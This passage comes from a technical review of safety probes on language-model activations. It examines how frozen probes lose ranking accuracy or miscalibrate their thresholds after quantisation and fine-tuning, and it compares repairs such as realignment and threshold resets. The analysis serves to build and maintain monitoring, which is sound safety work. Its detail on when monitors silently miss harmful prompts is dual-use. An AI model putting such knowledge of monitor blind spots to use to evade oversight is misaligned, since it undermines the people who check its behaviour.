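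The frozen probe therefore lost 0.150 and the refitted one 0.072. Ravulapalli and Chadha conclude that the old probe became less compatible with the model, but they decline to divide the loss into rotation and lost information. The loss of the original information could be larger than 0.072 if the refitted probes used signals that the base model didn't have, or smaller if the information survived in a form that a linear probe with limited training data can't read. The 0.072 figure is also uncertain because a separate measurement over checkpoints of code-reward training found no trend in refitted accuracy.

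An update can also increase the information available to a probe. Ravulapalli and Chadha refitted a probe at each public stage of OLMo-2-7B, and its accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off. But a refitted probe isn't always the better reference. In Jayabahu's game, probes refitted under new instructions reversed on rival trials, while the frozen probe still tracked the truth.

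### Staleness after quantisation and fine-tuning

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the largest test of frozen safety probes, covering two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained logistic probes for four properties on activations at the last prompt token, using six fixed layers and five random subsamples of the training data, and then updated the models in twelve ways. Some updates used quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The others were LoRA fine-tunes on general instructions, safety or privacy; merged versions of these fine-tunes; and QLoRA, which trains LoRA matrices on top of a quantised model.

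Each combination of model, property, update, layer and subsample is a cell, and 2,520 cells were available. Duan defined a big drop as a loss of at least 0.05 in AUROC, and a failure as a final AUROC below 0.70.

| Update | Cells | Median AUROC change | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three families | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
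| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models, but the exact percentages are less certain than they would be with 2,520 independent cells. Layers and subsamples of the same updated model aren't independent, and the merged models contain the same adapters as the unmerged ones. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight trained adapters, three LoRA and one QLoRA for each model. However, Duan retrained the safety adapter with three seeds, and the median change varied by at most 0.024.

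The results also depended heavily on the property. Quantisation caused only 16 of the 768 big drops, so Duan's counts give a narrow range for how often each probe had a big drop after fine-tuning alone.

| Property | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuning only | Median change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information in the text | 57.1% | 82% to 86% | −6.7 points |
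| Harmful request | 35.9% | 50% to 54% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situation | 21.0% | 28% to 31% | −11.7 points |
| Safe or unsafe XSTest prompt | 7.9% | 8% to 12% | −3.3 points |

Duan suggests that personal information may lie along low-variance directions, which fine-tuning can easily displace. A more direct cause may be that some of the fine-tunes taught the models to remove personal information, which changed how they process the text the probe is used on. But safety fine-tuning left the XSTest probe fairly stable, so training on related behaviour doesn't always make a probe stale.

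The last column shows that a small drop in AUROC can accompany a larger loss of recall (the true-positive rate) at a strict false-positive limit. The high-stakes probes lost a median of 0.014 in AUROC, but their recall fell by 11.7 points. Recall is measured here at the threshold that gives 1% false positives on the updated model, so resetting the threshold wouldn't recover the loss. The figures are noisy, though, because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, and 1% of those is one or two prompts.

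Duan retrained probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. He describes the damage as drift rather than erasure. By the argument above, retraining can't prove that the original signal survived, but it shows that an accurate linear monitor was usually still possible.

### When AUROC is stable and the threshold is wrong

Suppose a monitor's scores on benign prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 0.5 to every score, the same threshold flags every benign prompt that used to score above 1.83. The false-positive rate rises to 3.4%, while AUROC stays the same.

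The table adds harmful prompts with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.983 in every row.

| Change to every score | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% |
| Add 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% |
| Subtract 0.5 | 0.2% | 57% |
| Multiply by 1.3 | 3.7% | 89% |
| Multiply by 1.3, then add 0.5 | 8.0% | 94% |

The same shift in scores multiplies the false-positive rate by more when the threshold is stricter. Adding 0.5 to the scores multiplies the rate by 2.5 if the target was 5%, by 3.4 if it was 1%, and by 4.8 if it was 0.1%.

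In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found the same pattern in real models. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to the next release or training stage of the same model. They tested 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters, two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 pairs of update and dataset.

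AUROC moved by at most 0.0058 in any cell, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cells and fell by more than half in another. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral-7B went from its base version to its instruction-tuned one. On 100,000 benign prompts a day, false alarms would rise from about 1,000 to about 15,000. The true-positive rate also rose, from 40% to 79%, so the probe had become too sensitive without becoming much worse at ranking.

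The opposite failure is harder for a deployer to notice because it produces fewer alarms. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, while AUROC went from 0.978 to 0.973. Duan's criteria for a stale probe use only AUROC and would not have flagged any of the 18 cells.

Eight of the nine cells that started from a base model had at least double the intended false positives, but only two of the nine later updates to instruction-tuned models or training stages did. This difference could come from the prompt format rather than from base-to-chat updates being riskier, because Shire and Kim gave the base-model group raw prompts and most of the others chat templates. When they read the activations at the last position of the template instead of averaging over the user's message, three of the nine later updates changed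 category.

### How an update moves the threshold

A probe with weight vector w has an average score on benign prompts that changes by w·(μ′ − μ), where μ and μ′ are the prompts' mean activations before and after the update. The change can be large even if the mean activation moves almost at right angles to w, provided it moves far enough.

Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on different datasets and measured how far the mean benign activation moved at layer 12, with each coordinate scaled by its standard deviation. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the mean had moved 51 units. This movement had a cosine of only 0.041 with the probe, so about 2.1 units lay along the probe. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the mean had moved 29 units with a cosine of −0.001, or about −0.04 units along the probe. Averaged over layers, the false-positive rate differed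 from its target by a factor of about 10 after safety training and about 1.6 after general training.

Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training moving benign prompts towards the probe's harmful side. That would make sense if the model had become more cautious, but each dataset had only one training run. The error also didn't grow steadily with more training, as it was largest at 25 steps and smaller at 100 and 400.

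A change in the spread of benign scores also affects the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim shifted and rescaled the old benign scores to match the mean and standard deviation of the new ones, then calculated the resulting false-positive rate. This predicted rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate in 90% of the 63 cells for which they had preregistered the prediction. Among the 22 cells where the rate had changed appreciably, the prediction was that close in 77%, compared with 41% when they adjusted only the mean.

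### Equal loadings and unequal intercepts

Psychologists face the same problem when they give a questionnaire to two groups of people. They model a person's answer to an item as

s = ν + λη + ε,

where η is the trait, λ is the item's loading, ν is its intercept and ε is noise. Measurement invariance means that these parameters are the same in both groups. Equal loadings, called metric invariance, mean that one more unit of the trait raises the answer by the same amount in each group. Equal intercepts as well, called scalar invariance, mean that people with the same trait level give the same answer on average.

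Equal loadings don't guarantee equal intercepts. Suppose a translated question about sadness sounds milder than the original, so everyone who reads the translation answers half a point higher. The question still ranks people correctly within each language, but a clinic that uses one cut-off for both languages will refer too many readers of the translation. Comparing the groups' average answers would also wrongly suggest that readers of the translation are sadder.

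For a monitor, the two checkpoints are the groups, s is the probe's score and η is the harmfulness of the prompt. Adding 0.5 to every score changes the intercept ν but not the loading λ, and AUROC can't detect the change because it doesn't depend on ν. A stable AUROC also doesn't prove that the loadings are equal, because multiplying every score by 1.3 scales both λ and the noise, which leaves AUROC unchanged. A fixed threshold works as before only if the intercept, loading and noise all stay the same, or if their changes happen to cancel.

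A monitoring team can run identical prompts through both checkpoints and measure how each score changes, whereas a psychologist comparing two groups can't put the same people in both. This is enough to correct a threshold, but it doesn't explain the change. A higher average score could mean that the new model represents ordinary requests as more dangerous, or that an unrelated shift in the activations has a component along the probe's direction.

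The intercept can also change more for some prompts than for others. When Microsoft's Phi-3-mini became Phi-3.5-mini, the frozen probe's false-positive rate rose by a factor of 1.17 on general benign prompts and 2.18 on XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words. Resetting the threshold using general prompts would leave most of the XSTest increase in place.

### Realigning the activations

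Duan's main repair uses unlabelled anchor prompts to fit a linear map A from the updated model's activations x to the old model's activations, then applies the frozen probe to Ax.

Of the 216 cells in a targeted set, 105 didn't need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. For personal information, fine-tuning had lowered AUROC by 0.13 to 0.15 from its original 0.855, and the best realignments brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861. Random rotations and maps fitted on shuffled pairs made the probes worse, so the benefit depended on pairing the prompts correctly.

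The standard for a repair was lenient. A probe passed if it regained half its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, so one that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would pass at 0.90. The published averages for personal information and harmfulness were much better than this standard requires. However, Duan doesn't specify how he fitted the map. Unless a map is restricted to rotations, it can rebuild the old score from any new coordinates that predict it, so the success doesn't show that fine-tuning had merely rotated the activations.

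Shire and Kim tested whether realignment also restores the operating point. They fitted a Procrustes rotation and a ridge map (an unrestricted linear map with a penalty on large entries) on 1,000 stored benign prompts, and left the probe and threshold unchanged. They counted a result as a miss if the false-positive rate was more than 1.5 times its target or less than two-thirds of it. The ridge map missed in all 27 cases (the 18 cells and nine fine-tuning runs), and the Procrustes rotation missed in 13 of them.

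Both maps replace the new mean activation with the old one, so they remove the shift in the average score on the prompts used for fitting. They don't guarantee that the scores have the correct spread. If scores are normally distributed and the target false-positive rate is 1%, their standard deviation must be within about 6% or 7% of its old value for the rate to stay within Shire and Kim's limits. A standard deviation that is 15% too small gives a false-positive rate of 0.3%, and one that is 15% too large gives 2.2%.

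A rotation can't undo a general stretching of the activations. A ridge map can stretch, but its predictions usually vary less than their targets. If the map explains 80% of the variance in the old benign scores, its output has a standard deviation of 0.89 and the false-positive rate is about 0.5%. Both maps are also fitted to minimise the average error over thousands of coordinates, while the threshold depends on one direction and on roughly the top ten prompts in 1,000 by score.

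Shire and Kim's data support only part of this explanation. The mean and spread of the realigned scores predicted the false-positive rate within a factor of 1.5 in every Procrustes case, but in only about 60% of cases for the ridge map on public updates, so the shape of the upper tail must also matter. In an earlier run, Shire and Kim also incorrectly predicted how much each map would shrink the spread.

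The two studies are compatible. Duan repaired rankings that fine-tuning had damaged, whereas in Shire and Kim's cells the ranking was intact and only the threshold was wrong.

### Resetting the threshold

A simpler repair is to score the stored benign prompts with the updated model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine cells that started from base models, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The false-positive rate depends only on where the threshold falls among the benign scores, so the method works however the update shifts or stretches those scores, and the team doesn't have to know how the activations moved.

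An average over many random splits doesn't show how much the false-positive rate can vary after a single threshold reset. If a team aims for a 1% rate using 1,000 benign prompts, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score, and the actual rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The team should therefore expect a rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%. Using 10,000 prompts would reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 points.

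Resetting the threshold doesn't restore lost detection. After Mistral-7B's instruction tuning, the reset probe caught 35% of harmful prompts in one dataset, down from 40% before the update, and 63% in the other, down from 71%. In the other base-model tests, detection stayed close to its old level or improved. The benign prompts used for the reset must come from the same kind of traffic as those that set the original threshold. The team must also be able to trust them, because anyone who can alter the stored set can move the threshold.

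Another repair recomputes the mean and standard deviation that the probe uses to scale each coordinate. It worked fairly well on a balanced set of harmful and benign prompts, but on realistic traffic with 1% harmful prompts it produced 5 to 24 times as many false positives as intended. The original mean came from balanced training data, so it lay about halfway between the two classes. Recomputing it on almost entirely benign traffic moves the mean to the benign class, which raises every score.

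A team can decide whether a reset is needed by counting how many stored benign prompts now exceed the old threshold. Shire and Kim tried this on 156 combinations of base-model update and layer. It detected 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on Duan's AUROC criteria detected 2%. The counting method gave no false alarm in 89% of the remaining cases.

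### Why some studies find staleness and others good transfer

Duan found frequent losses of ranking after fine-tuning, while Tsatsos and Shire and Kim found almost none. Their experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Update | Activations | Change in frozen AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | LoRA and QLoRA fine-tunes | Last token, six fixed layers | Medians of −0.037 to −0.057 |
| Tsatsos | Distillation, instruction tuning | Mean of last eight tokens, selected layer | −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest |
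| Shire and Kim | 16 public updates | Mean of the prompt or user message, selected layer | Within ±0.006 |

The choice of property explains part of the disagreement. Tsatsos used XSTest, and Duan's XSTest probes were also stable, with a median change of −0.005. Duan's high rates come mainly from probes for personal information and harmful requests.

The property can't explain everything, because *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) also used XSTest and found clear losses. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models to refuse, using only 256 or 512 examples. Shire and Kim put the resulting drop in AUROC at 0.051 to 0.097, averaged over layers. A small LoRA fine-tune can therefore damage a probe more than a developer's full instruction tuning does, perhaps because it concentrates on the behaviour in question. Quantisation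 alone caused no comparable loss, which agrees with Duan.

The choice of layer probably also matters. Duan's six layers include some that a deployer would avoid, whereas Tsatsos, like Shire and Kim, chose a layer where the probe worked well before the update. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by up to 0.106. With a weaker penalty on the probe's weights, the largest fall was 0.157. The stronger penalty may also help explain why their probes kept working after the update, because it pulls a probe towards the difference of means, which is more repeatable.

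Averaging over tokens may also help. When Shire and Kim read only the last position of the template, as Duan did, the largest AUROC loss among the nine later updates was 0.048, compared with 0.004 when they averaged. They also selected new layers and penalties, so averaging may not account for the whole difference. Even their own LoRA fine-tunes, with a median change of about −0.009, did much less damage than Duan's, and they regard that difference as unexplained. Testing these factors one at a time on the same updated models would show how much each contributes.

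The conclusion also depends on the criterion. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged more harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the distilled models than on the base models, so an operator would have seen the monitor get worse even though AUROC was stable.

Bakker and Louizos found that relative representations make a monitor less sensitive to such updates. Their version joins the activations from every layer into one vector, then measures its angles to the vectors of several hundred anchor prompts. Probes trained on these angles lost less AUROC after updates than ordinary probes did. When moved between separately trained models, the angle-based probes kept on average at least 85% of their AUROC above chance, but they sometimes failed even where the property was still easy to decode. Angles to anchors can often preserve the ranking of scores, but a team would still need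 to check the threshold against the new model's scores on benign inputs.
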